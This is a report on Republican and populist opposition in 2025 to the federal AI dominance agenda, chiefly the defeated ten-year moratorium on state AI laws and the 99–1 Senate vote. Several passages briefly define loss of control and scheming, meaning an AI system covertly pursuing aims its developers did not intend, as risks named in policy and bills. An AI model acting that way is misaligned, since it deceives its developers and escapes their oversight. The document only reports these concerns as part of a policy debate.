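# Congressional and populist-right dissent from the federal AI dominance agenda in 2025

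## The federal AI dominance agenda and the Republicans who objected

In 2025 the second Trump administration made American dominance in artificial intelligence a goal of federal policy. It pursued this goal through deregulation, rapid construction of data centres and power supply, and exports of American technology to allies. This report calls these policies the "dominance agenda". Officials described AI as a race that the United States had to win, and Vice President JD Vance told foreign governments that worrying about safety would not win it.

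Part of Trump's own coalition, including senators, governors, state attorneys general, religious conservatives and the broadcaster Steve Bannon, resisted plans to stop states from regulating AI. A few Republicans in Congress also proposed federal controls. In the best-known clash, on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. It is hard to tell how much of this resistance had to do with the dangers of AI. A Republican might want states to keep their powers because he fears superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, or simply because he thinks states should write their own laws.

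### Two orders, a speech and a plan

President Biden had set federal AI policy in an October 2023 executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of the technology. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order was one of 78 items rescinded in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and Trump gave no reason specific to AI.

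Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump declared it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to have them suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The text mentions AI safety only in the title of Biden's order. It contains nothing about the states, and because it changed only what federal agencies did, state legislatures remained as free to regulate AI as before.

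Vance explained the thinking on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of international meetings on AI. He had come to talk about AI opportunity, he said, and not about AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he made four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard".
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
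- AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship.
- The administration would keep AI's growth "pro-worker".

He also refused to sign the summit's final statement, as Deseret News (2025) reported.

Vance's second argument against safety rules was that the companies demanding regulation most aggressively were very often those that already led the market. When a giant firm asks for safety rules, he said, a government should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the firm. This populist argument starts from the same distrust of large technology companies that Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri express, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Vance also promised that AI would never replace human beings and that American workers would have a seat at the table in all major federal decisions, promises that the populists could later hold against the administration.

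The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, with an introduction signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. Its recommendations were grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under innovation, agencies would repeal rules that hindered AI, and the Federal Trade Commission would review investigations begun under Biden. The infrastructure recommendations covered faster permits for data centres, a larger electricity grid and more chip factories. The international recommendations combined exports of complete American AI systems to allies with tighter control over what reached adversaries.

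The Senate had rejected the moratorium three weeks earlier, and the plan contains a milder substitute. Agencies with discretionary money for AI would consider a state's "regulatory climate" and limit funding where state rules might make the money less effective. In the same passage, the officials promised not to interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation, but they did not define "prudent." *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET at Georgetown University, left open whether pressure from the executive branch would meet the resistance that had defeated the moratorium in Congress. Trump tested that in December with the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order directed against state AI laws.

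The plan did address some risks. Its signatories wrote that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They gave the job of testing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had been the AI Safety Institute under Biden. They wanted federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for this work. The section on research, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with the admission that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and recommends a military research programme on interpretability (finding out why a model does what it does) and on control. Bullock (2025) welcomed the passage on frontier testing as one of the most promising in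 the document in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI.

These provisions have limits. The government would test models "in partnership with" their developers, and the passage on frontier testing does not require developers to submit a model or empower the government to hold one back. The firmest safety requirement is on laboratories, in biosecurity. Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The passage on frontier testing lists weapons, cyberattacks and tampering by foreign powers as dangers, but not loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. The officials justified research on control mainly on the grounds that the armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behaviour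 nobody can predict. The administration and its Republican critics had more common ground on testing than Vance's speech would suggest, but they disagreed about whether it should be compulsory and which dangers it should cover.

### The factions

The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials in Trump's coalition who favour rapid AI development. Its view was represented in the White House by Sacks and Kratsios and in the Senate by Ted Cruz of Texas, who strongly backed the moratorium. Outside government its best-known figures include Elon Musk and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Sriram Krishnan, who advised on AI under Sacks, had been a partner at Andreessen's firm.

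The populist right consists of conservatives who put workers, families, faith and nation above business interests. Hawley was its leading voice on AI in the Senate, and Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was its leading voice in the House. Bannon, chief strategist in Trump's first White House, spoke to the movement's base through his *War Room* podcast.

State officials had their own powers to defend. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders against the moratorium. A bipartisan majority of state attorneys general later opposed limits on state AI laws too, among them the Idaho Republican Raúl Labrador, according to The Spokesman-Review. Such officials had policy reasons to object as well as self-interest. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) reported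 in May that both Republican-led and Democratic-led states were already writing laws against consumer harms from AI.

Family and religious groups based their arguments on concern for children and human dignity. Most did not want to halt AI development. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Nicky Woolf quotes a May 2025 letter to the White House in which Christian ministers asked for the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" and said they did not want it to slow. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that evangelical unease came from a deeper conviction that God made human beings in his image and that nothing should supersede them.

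In *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) adds a national security camp, whose main dispute with the administration was over sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Hawley also belongs to this camp, so the camps overlap. Tim Estes, the founder of a company that uses AI to make the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that the populist, family and security camps together make up more than 80 per cent of Trump's base. The article cites no survey for the figure, and Estes was himself involved in the dispute.

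The quarrel between populists and technologists is also older than the fight over AI laws. New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism*, an essay hostile to both men, dates the open break to the last weeks of 2024, when Krishnan's appointment set off a fight over visas for skilled foreign workers. Musk defended the visas and Bannon called them a scam. Woolf reports further friction in 2025 over the Epstein files and the strikes on Iran. Some of the anger at AI companies was therefore anger at their owners, which populists would have directed at something else if AI had never come up.

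### Preemption and the sixty-vote rule

Two rules shaped the contest, one constitutional and one from Senate procedure. The first, preemption, means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), preemption can be express, where Congress writes it into a statute, or implied, where courts infer it from the statute's purpose or from a conflict between the two laws. The moratorium would have preempted state law expressly. According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, it would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

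Congress usually preempts state rules by replacing them with a national rule, but in this case it had little to replace them with. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted in June 2025 that Congress had enacted no law giving federal agencies broad authority over AI. This gap was the central issue for many critics, and a Republican could accept one national standard in principle while rejecting a ban on state laws that put no federal rules in their place.

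The second piece is the Senate's voting threshold. A simple majority passes a bill, but the Senate must first end debate, which for most bills takes three-fifths of its members, or 60 votes. The main way around this is reconciliation, a budget procedure that limits Senate debate to 20 hours, so ending it doesn't take 60 votes. But under the Byrd rule, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2025) sets out, any senator can challenge a provision that changes neither federal spending nor revenue, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its real purpose. If the challenge succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Setting the challenge aside takes 60 votes. Sponsors who wanted to use reconciliation to override state AI laws therefore had to tie the override to federal money.

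Republican dissenters could block a measure much more easily than they could pass one. Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats in 2025, and Vance could break a tie, so four Republicans voting with a united Democratic side could defeat a reconciliation measure. A Republican who wanted to pass an AI safety law needed 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House, and the signature of a president committed to deregulation. A successful block is therefore weaker evidence of a deep split than a successful bill would be.

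### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Republicans who spoke of AI's dangers in 2025 often meant different things. Present harms are the damage AI products already do, such as deepfakes, fraud and harm to children from chatbots. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or lasting loss of human control. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI described these to Woolf as "two big buckets" of concern.

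The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A law that lets parents sue a chatbot company does little to keep a future system under control, and federal testing of frontier models for dangerous capabilities may not help a lonely teenager who uses a chatbot. People can also distrust the industry without believing that AI will cause a catastrophe. The investor Roger McNamee, a severe critic of the AI companies, told Woolf that statistical processing of stored data could lead to existential risk only through mass unemployment and the revolution that might follow.

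Politicians often grouped AI's present harms with its predicted risks. In September 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to test advanced AI. Their list of "adverse AI incidents", reported in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, includes loss of control, scheming (an AI system's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend), and the erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Job losses fit neither category well, because some workers may already be losing work to AI, while the mass unemployment that populists warn of is a forecast.

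### How many, on what ground, at what cost

One way to measure the depth of the split is to count the Republicans who broke with the White House. Those who objected while the outcome was still in doubt are better evidence than the full tally of a lopsided vote, because politicians like to join a winning side.

Not everyone who opposed the moratorium feared catastrophe from AI. Sanders and the 16 other governors who objected endorsed "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance" and opposed only losing the power to protect their citizens, so they should be counted as dissenters but not among those who fear catastrophe. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026), a law journal article on the failed moratorium, treats the affair as a struggle between federal preemption and state autonomy, which is probably the right description for many participants. A useful test is to ask what would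 have satisfied the objector. Once the moratorium failed, a governor who wanted only to keep state powers could be satisfied however fast companies built more capable systems, but someone who feared loss of control could not.

A governor who signs a letter alongside 16 colleagues takes little political risk, but a politician who votes against the president's main bill, or sponsors a law that the White House and the largest technology companies oppose, can lose Trump's support and face well-funded opponents in the next election. Woolf reports that in August 2025 technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections, to be used against politicians sceptical of AI. The threat was more immediate for House members, who all had to run in 2026, than for Hawley, who had won re-election in 2024 and would not face voters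 again until 2030.

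## The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and the 99–1 Senate vote

The moratorium began as a proposal by Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, who in May 2024 suggested a "learning period" in which states would hold off from regulating AI. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, the idea gained support early in 2025, when the White House invited comments on its planned AI strategy. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all responded by asking for some form of federal preemption of state AI laws.

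Several of these requests were narrower than what Republicans in Congress later proposed. Google wanted a national framework for frontier models to replace state rules. The trade group TechNet suggested a moratorium, but only on state laws about developing frontier models, and only until national standards existed. Even Jay Obernolte, a Republican who promoted the moratorium in the House, had said in February that Congress could not "preempt something with nothing". The clause that reached the House floor in May would have preempted state laws without putting federal rules in their place.

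### The House clause

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released the text of the moratorium late on a Sunday night in May 2025, and the committee took it up the following Tuesday, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). The moratorium was a short passage in the "One Big Beautiful Bill", the reconciliation bill that contained most of Trump's domestic programme. It barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, as quoted in TCAI's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*. Because it banned enforcement, it covered existing laws as well as future ones. It also applied to much more than chatbots, since automated decision systems include software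 that helps to decide who gets a job or a flat.

The moratorium exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, generally applicable laws that happened to affect AI, and reasonable fees, according to NACo's *Congress considers moratorium on state and local AI lawmaking*, a guide for county governments. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that shortly before the House floor vote, the drafters also exempted state laws with criminal penalties. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May.

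Marjorie Taylor Greene was one of the 215 who voted for the bill. On 3 June she wrote on X that she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to the clause and would have voted no "if I had known this was in there". *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's report for The Verge, treats this admission as the moment when pro-Trump media took up the issue. Greene promised to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the clause intact, and her switch alone would have defeated it if every other vote had stayed the same as in May.

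### The Byrd rule and the broadband money

In the Senate, the clause risked removal under the Byrd rule unless 60 senators voted to keep it, because a bare ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money. Any redraft had to satisfy the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules.

Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband grants. His first redraft, released on 5 June, would deny the grants to states that regulated AI, as TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reported. The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a fund of about $42.5 billion for extending internet access. The parliamentarian accepted the arrangement on 21 June, which surprised lobbyists on both sides. Jason Van Beek, who had been a Senate aide for two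 decades and was now lobbying against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told Obsolete that he had never seen such a ruling.

Senators then disagreed about how much money was at stake. In a revised text of 25 June, Cruz renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and made it a condition of $500 million in new BEAD funding for AI infrastructure. His office told reporters that states could decline this money and keep regulating. The older BEAD money was safe because the government had already committed, or "obligated", it to particular states, and the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that the condition applied only to the new funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) called this a $40 billion disagreement, because Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the condition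 covered the entire programme.

In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell set out how the moratorium condition could apply to money already allocated to the states. The condition covered money under "this section", which meant the whole BEAD statute. Washington had committed money to the states, but no state had yet committed any to the companies that would lay the cables, so the condition could take effect at that second step. The Commerce Department also gained the power to take back a state's allocation and reissue it with the condition attached. Cantwell used the example of Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI. On her reading, Utah could not pay any contractor until it certified that it had stopped enforcing that law, even if it never asked for any of the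 new money.

On the day Cruz's committee described the scheme as optional, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made Cruz's position harder to defend by writing on X that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws". The Center for American Progress (2025) pointed out in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* that an optional grant could hardly do that unless every state had to accept the terms. The centre is a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, but the parliamentarian lent its reading of the text some support by reopening the question on 26 June and advising Cruz to rewrite the provision. The parliamentarian approved the 27 June version, under which a state risked its share of the older money only if it accepted some of the new. Cantwell's strongest point no longer applied, but she still maintained that Lutnick could press states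 into taking the new money because he had to approve their spending plans.

The broadband condition got the moratorium past the Byrd rule but hurt it politically, because it would have hit rural Republican states hardest. Obsolete compared Montana and New York, which expected similar sums from BEAD, equal to 22 per cent of Montana's state budget but only 0.3 per cent of New York's. New York could afford to refuse the money and keep its AI laws, while Montana would have found this much harder. Cruz had presented the moratorium as protection against Democratic states, but they were better able to ignore it than Republican ones.

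### The patchwork argument

Supporters of the moratorium said that companies sell the same AI product nationwide, so 50 legislatures would be writing 50 sets of rules for the same thing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was hard to imagine how his company would comply with them all (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, made a constitutional argument to Fortune (2025) that Congress should regulate a market that crosses state lines. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals pending.

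Start-ups had the most sympathetic case for the moratorium. A company with 12 employees has to read the same statutes as Google, and the cost takes a much larger share of its budget. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes the American Innovators Network, which represents such firms, calling the patchwork of state laws "a complete barrier to entry". This was also the supporters' best answer to the populists, because rules that only large companies can afford to follow would strengthen those companies. However, none of the 11 statements quoted in the document includes a cost estimate, and lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were also working for the moratorium.

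Cruz argued that the moratorium was urgent because of China, telling the Daily Caller News Foundation (2025) that whoever lost the AI race would live with Chinese economic dominance for a generation. He cited the internet of the 1990s as a precedent, saying that light regulation under Bill Clinton had let American firms outgrow their European rivals. He also had a partisan reason. He complained that a new Colorado law, which requires companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems, turned AI into "the left's DEI police", and he feared that California would write rules for everyone.

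Critics replied that differing state laws do not necessarily conflict. Obsolete asked the moratorium's supporters on X to name two state AI laws that a company could not obey at the same time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that backed the moratorium, answered that state legislation contained 57 different definitions of AI, but he named no incompatible laws. Companies can usually satisfy every state by following the strictest one, but that state then in effect makes national policy, which was Cruz's complaint about California. The comparison with China was less persuasive, since China regulated AI more strictly than the United States and was still catching up.

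The critics also asked what would replace the state laws. When Congress set aside state rules on food labels in 1990 and on trucking in 1994, it put federal rules in their place. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the New York Times that he understood the wish for simpler rules, but that a moratorium without a plan for a federal response would leave the states unable to act and the country with no national policy as a backstop. Supporters answered that the pause would give Congress time to write a national law. The bill did not require Congress to do so, and Congress had tried for years to pass a general privacy law and failed, which gave opponents good reason to doubt that it would.

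### Who objected, and on what grounds

Republican objectors relied most on federalism. In their letter of 27 June, Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors (2025) praised the bill but described the AI clause as "one small portion" that threatened the work states had done to protect people from AI misuse. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) listed the other signatories' states: six in the South (Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Tennessee), five in the Midwest (Iowa, Missouri, Nebraska and the two Dakotas) and five in the West (Alaska, Idaho, Montana, Utah and Wyoming). Many of these states are rural and conservative, and several had passed AI laws.

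A bipartisan group of state attorneys general also wrote, 40 of them by most accounts, though Nguyen and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee give 37. They warned that the moratorium would cancel laws against AI-generated sexual images, deceptive deepfakes, phone scams and software that landlords use to set rents. More than 260 state legislators signed a third letter, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. They came from both parties and all 50 states. In the passages reproduced in TCAI's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, they reminded Congress of its long inaction on privacy and social media.

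Child safety gave the objection its emotional force. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass protections for children against AI when she heard of the moratorium. She told Woolf that the state would be unable to repair the damage for two years, because its legislature meets every other year. Megan Garcia of Florida, who has sued a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, wrote to Congress that the moratorium would be a licence to sell dangerous products "with impunity".

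Blackburn also raised the interests of musicians. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, for which Nashville's music industry had campaigned, forbids the use of AI to copy an artist's voice or likeness without consent. *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025), published after the vote, lists the harms that concerned her as copyright infringement, the copying of voices and likenesses, and sexual abuse material. She accepted preemption in principle but wanted Congress to pass her own bills on children's safety, artists' rights and privacy first, and she was content for those bills to override state law.

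Few of these people opposed the dominance agenda itself. In the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that campaigned against the moratorium, said that everyone in the movement wanted to beat China but that they disagreed about how. In the same article, Thierer, who devised the moratorium, blamed his side's defeat on Republican "animus surrounding Big Tech".

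### The five-year deal

By the last week of June, Blackburn was the moratorium's most prominent Republican critic in the Senate. On 25 June she, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky wrote to the majority leader, John Thune, asking him to drop it from the bill. She was also negotiating with Cruz and had offered him a two-year pause, and on 29 June they agreed on five years.

The new text listed the kinds of state law that Blackburn wanted to save, including laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. States could keep enforcing these as "generally applicable" laws if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that Blackburn also hoped the deal would persuade Cruz to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, which had to pass through his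 committee.

That same evening the lawyers Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, published an analysis arguing that the text would not protect the laws it named. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, and its burden falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find that burden "disproportionate". Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, noted that the phrase about burdens followed a comma at the end of a long list, which suggested that it applied to every item and not only to the last one, the common law. They conceded that other readings were possible but expected companies to litigate the question anyway. Chilson disagreed and told Reason that the new wording made the laws Blackburn cared about more likely to survive.

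Cantwell criticized the deal on different grounds. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* gives a long list of laws she thought were at risk, many of them in Republican states. Arkansas, for example, has banned automatic dialling for telemarketing since 1981. Cantwell argued that the moratorium would override this law because it treats dialling by machine differently from dialling by a person, and so was not generally applicable.

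### Thirty June

On Monday morning, the Senate was beginning its "vote-a-rama", the marathon of amendment votes before a budget bill passes. Republicans appeared to have the votes for the five-year moratorium, and most people in Washington thought the matter was settled. Nguyen's account of the next 20 hours begins at 8 a.m., when Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist with access to Trump, called Steve Bannon and asked for the first hour of his *War Room* programme. Davis thought the compromise was worse than the original and wanted to defeat it.

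For the rest of the day Bannon, Davis and their guests urged listeners to phone their senators about what they called an "AI amnesty" for technology companies. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts, or about 170 for each of the 53 Republican offices if spread evenly. Bannon also spoke to Blackburn and told her that his audience would support her and that she need not compromise. At about 6 p.m. he announced on air that she had left the deal, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she had not. Blackburn confirmed it at 8 p.m., saying that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". An hour later she and Cantwell filed an amendment to delete the whole section.

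Bannon and Davis claimed the victory, and the Republican staffers and lobbyists Nguyen spoke to agreed with them, as did Van Beek, who had been on the same side. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. She also faced other pressures that day. Advocacy groups had sent Arnold and Bullock's analysis to the Senate leadership, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* attributes her withdrawal to protests from child safety advocates, Republican governors and House Republicans. Blackburn had opposed the moratorium for weeks and had accepted a compromise on the understanding that it protected Tennessee's laws. Once she doubted that it did, she had her own reason to withdraw. The calls probably made it harder for her to stay and easier to leave, but nobody can now separate their effect from that of her own doubts.

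Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, then joined Blackburn's amendment. Cruz spoke on the floor at 4:04 a.m. on 1 July, and voting opened five minutes later. At 4:24 a.m. the Senate Press Gallery (2025) recorded a 99–1 vote on amendment 2814 (record vote 363). The Senate passed the bill without the moratorium shortly after noon, the House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day.

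### What the vote measured

Nearly all of the Senate's 47 Democrats and allied independents wanted the clause out, so removing it depended on whether a fourth Republican would join them. Republican senators' statements from before the night of 30 June are the useful evidence, because opposing the clause then still meant going against Cruz and much of the leadership.

The Texas Tribune (2025) named four ardent opponents of the moratorium on 27 June. Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025) had already reported Paul's opposition on 12 June, and Townhall (2025) quoted a Punchbowl News report that added Kevin Cramer to the list of opponents. Others, such as Rick Scott, expressed only unease, and *GOP squares off over AI ban* (2025) reported that Scott was undecided.

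| Republican senator | Position before the night of 30 June | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (Missouri) | Opposed; vowed on Bannon's programme to remove the clause | The Texas Tribune |
| Rand Paul (Kentucky) | Opposed; said he would vote for an amendment | The Texas Tribune |
| Marsha Blackburn (Tennessee) | Opposed the ten-year version, then accepted five years | Nguyen |
| Ron Johnson (Wisconsin) | Opposed | The Texas Tribune |
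| Kevin Cramer (North Dakota) | Said he was against it | Townhall |
| Rick Scott (Florida) | Would not commit himself; said he liked states' rights | *GOP squares off over AI ban* |
| John Cornyn (Texas) | Concerned about the effect on a new Texas AI law | The Texas Tribune |

Only Hawley and Paul clearly opposed the moratorium from early June to the end. Blackburn was willing to vote for a five-year version until the afternoon of 30 June. Johnson and Cramer had opposed the earlier version, but the people counting votes that evening seem to have assumed that both would support the five-year deal, which never came to a vote. Nguyen reports an unofficial tally of 50 to 50 after Blackburn changed sides, which implies that she, Hawley and Paul were the only Republicans counted against the moratorium. Collins then broke the tie, so four Republicans were ready to remove the moratorium while the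 result was in doubt, or perhaps six if Johnson and Cramer had kept to their earlier position. Of the 52 Republicans who voted to remove it, at least 46 therefore joined after the outcome was settled.

Some of the 46 may have been glad to drop the moratorium. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that several conservatives had been uncomfortable about voting for Trump's bill with the AI clause in it, and the governors' letter had given senators from 17 states a respectable reason for unease. But a senator's private unease is weak evidence of a split if that senator would have voted for the moratorium anyway.

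Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium. He had already lost by then, and a contested roll-call vote would have forced his colleagues to choose publicly between the technology industry and their own governors for no gain. He acknowledged on the floor that many of them "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. He withdrew the compromise and urged the Senate to remove the provision. He blamed "outside interests", including China, the governor of California and a teachers' union leader, but did not mention the Republican governors.

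Party leaders had their own reason to want the matter closed. The whole bill passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie and Collins, Paul and Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it, so one more Republican defection would have sunk it. Greene had threatened to vote no in the House, where the final margin was only 218 to 214. The near-unanimous vote also helped the moratorium's opponents, who had feared that Thune would restore the clause at the last moment in a package of amendments passed on party lines. Reversing a 99–1 vote this way would have been much more embarrassing than reversing a 51–49 one.

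Tillis cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, and accounts of his reasons differ. He had announced his retirement the Sunday before, after falling out with Trump over the bill, and had said of his retirement that he now had "pure freedom to call balls and strikes". Some people thought he was voting against every amendment on principle. The Senate Press Gallery's log of that night does not quite fit this, because at 1:53 a.m. every Republican, including Tillis, voted to waive the budget rules for a colleague's amendment on teachers. He may have supported the moratorium on its merits, but one vote by a retiring senator at odds with his party is not a measure of support for Cruz.

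### What Trump wanted

Sacks and Lutnick publicly supported the moratorium, and Davis said that they and Cruz had pressed the president hard to endorse it. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the five-year deal "a terrific agreement" when they spoke the previous night. The claim is plausible, since Nguyen also heard that Trump had approved the deal over the weekend, but Trump himself never repeated it. Davis said he texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Lobbyists expected a presidential statement at 1 a.m. that would have given nervous Republicans political cover to vote for the moratorium, but none came. After the vote, the White House said that Trump was "fully supportive" of the bill as the Senate had passed it, and Axios noted that he had never said anything specific about the ban.

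Trump had said nothing in public about the moratorium, which makes the vote weaker evidence of rebellion. On 28 June Cruz had predicted success, saying that few Republicans were "eager to defy President Trump", but in the end none of them had to. They disagreed with his advisers, and an activist with access to him was telling them they were right. A clear endorsement from Trump on the Monday evening might well have kept Blackburn or Collins in line, and either vote would have been enough to save the moratorium.

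Blackburn suffered some political damage for withdrawing from her agreement with the chairman whose committee controlled her main bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. A lobbyist told Axios that her withdrawal had stalled any momentum the bill still had. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee where the moratorium began, said within days that he would keep working for preemption, and Republicans tried again before the end of the year.

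### Catastrophic risk among the stated reasons

Almost no Republican who publicly fought the moratorium gave catastrophic risk as the reason. Greene came closest. In one post, which Obsolete quotes, she refused to vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. In another, she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, so tying the states' hands was dangerous. The second argument is a serious one, because a ten-year ban depends on a prediction about what the technology will be like when it ends. In both posts, though, she was defending the states' right to make laws, and she proposed no safeguards against AI itself. A group of hardline conservatives made a similar argument in a letter to Senate Republicans, warning that Congress "does not fully understand the implications" of AI.

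Organisations worried about loss of control also joined the campaign against the moratorium, but they usually led with other arguments. The Alliance for Secure AI was an exception, preparing advertisements that reminded conservative audiences of past warnings by Republican politicians, including Cruz, about superhuman AI "going rogue". After the moratorium's defeat, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called it a "Big Tech power grab" and said that preemption was unacceptable until Congress had set robust safety rules. A political consultant who advised opponents of the moratorium told Obsolete that Republican lawmakers against it fell into two groups, those who resented special treatment for Big Tech and those who cared about states' rights, and did not mention a group that feared the technology itself.

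The terms of the Blackburn–Cruz deal are better evidence than the participants' statements because they show what Blackburn, the decisive senator, was prepared to give up. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, which would require developers of the most powerful models to carry out safety tests and risk assessments. Blackburn accepted a deal that did not exempt such laws, and she later changed her mind because of concerns about children and artists.

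Transformer called the result a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety. It judged that the moratorium would probably have passed if it had covered only laws like SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models that the governor vetoed in 2024. TechNet had proposed something close to this narrower version. Congress never voted on it, so the claim can't be tested, but it fits what Blackburn was willing to sign. The narrower version would have left the moratorium's opponents without most of their case about deepfakes, musicians and robocalls, and without the attorneys general and parents who had made it.

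The public arguments against the moratorium may understate how much the campaigners worried about catastrophe. Campaigners can use whichever argument works on the person they are lobbying, and one who fears superintelligence has no reason to raise it with a senator worried about Nashville's musicians. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI, all groups with an interest in AI safety, helped build the coalition and supplied the analysis that undermined the deal. The public arguments are a better guide to the concerns of the senators, who heard them and repeated the ones about children, artists and the states.

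## The June 2025 House hearing where members raised superintelligence

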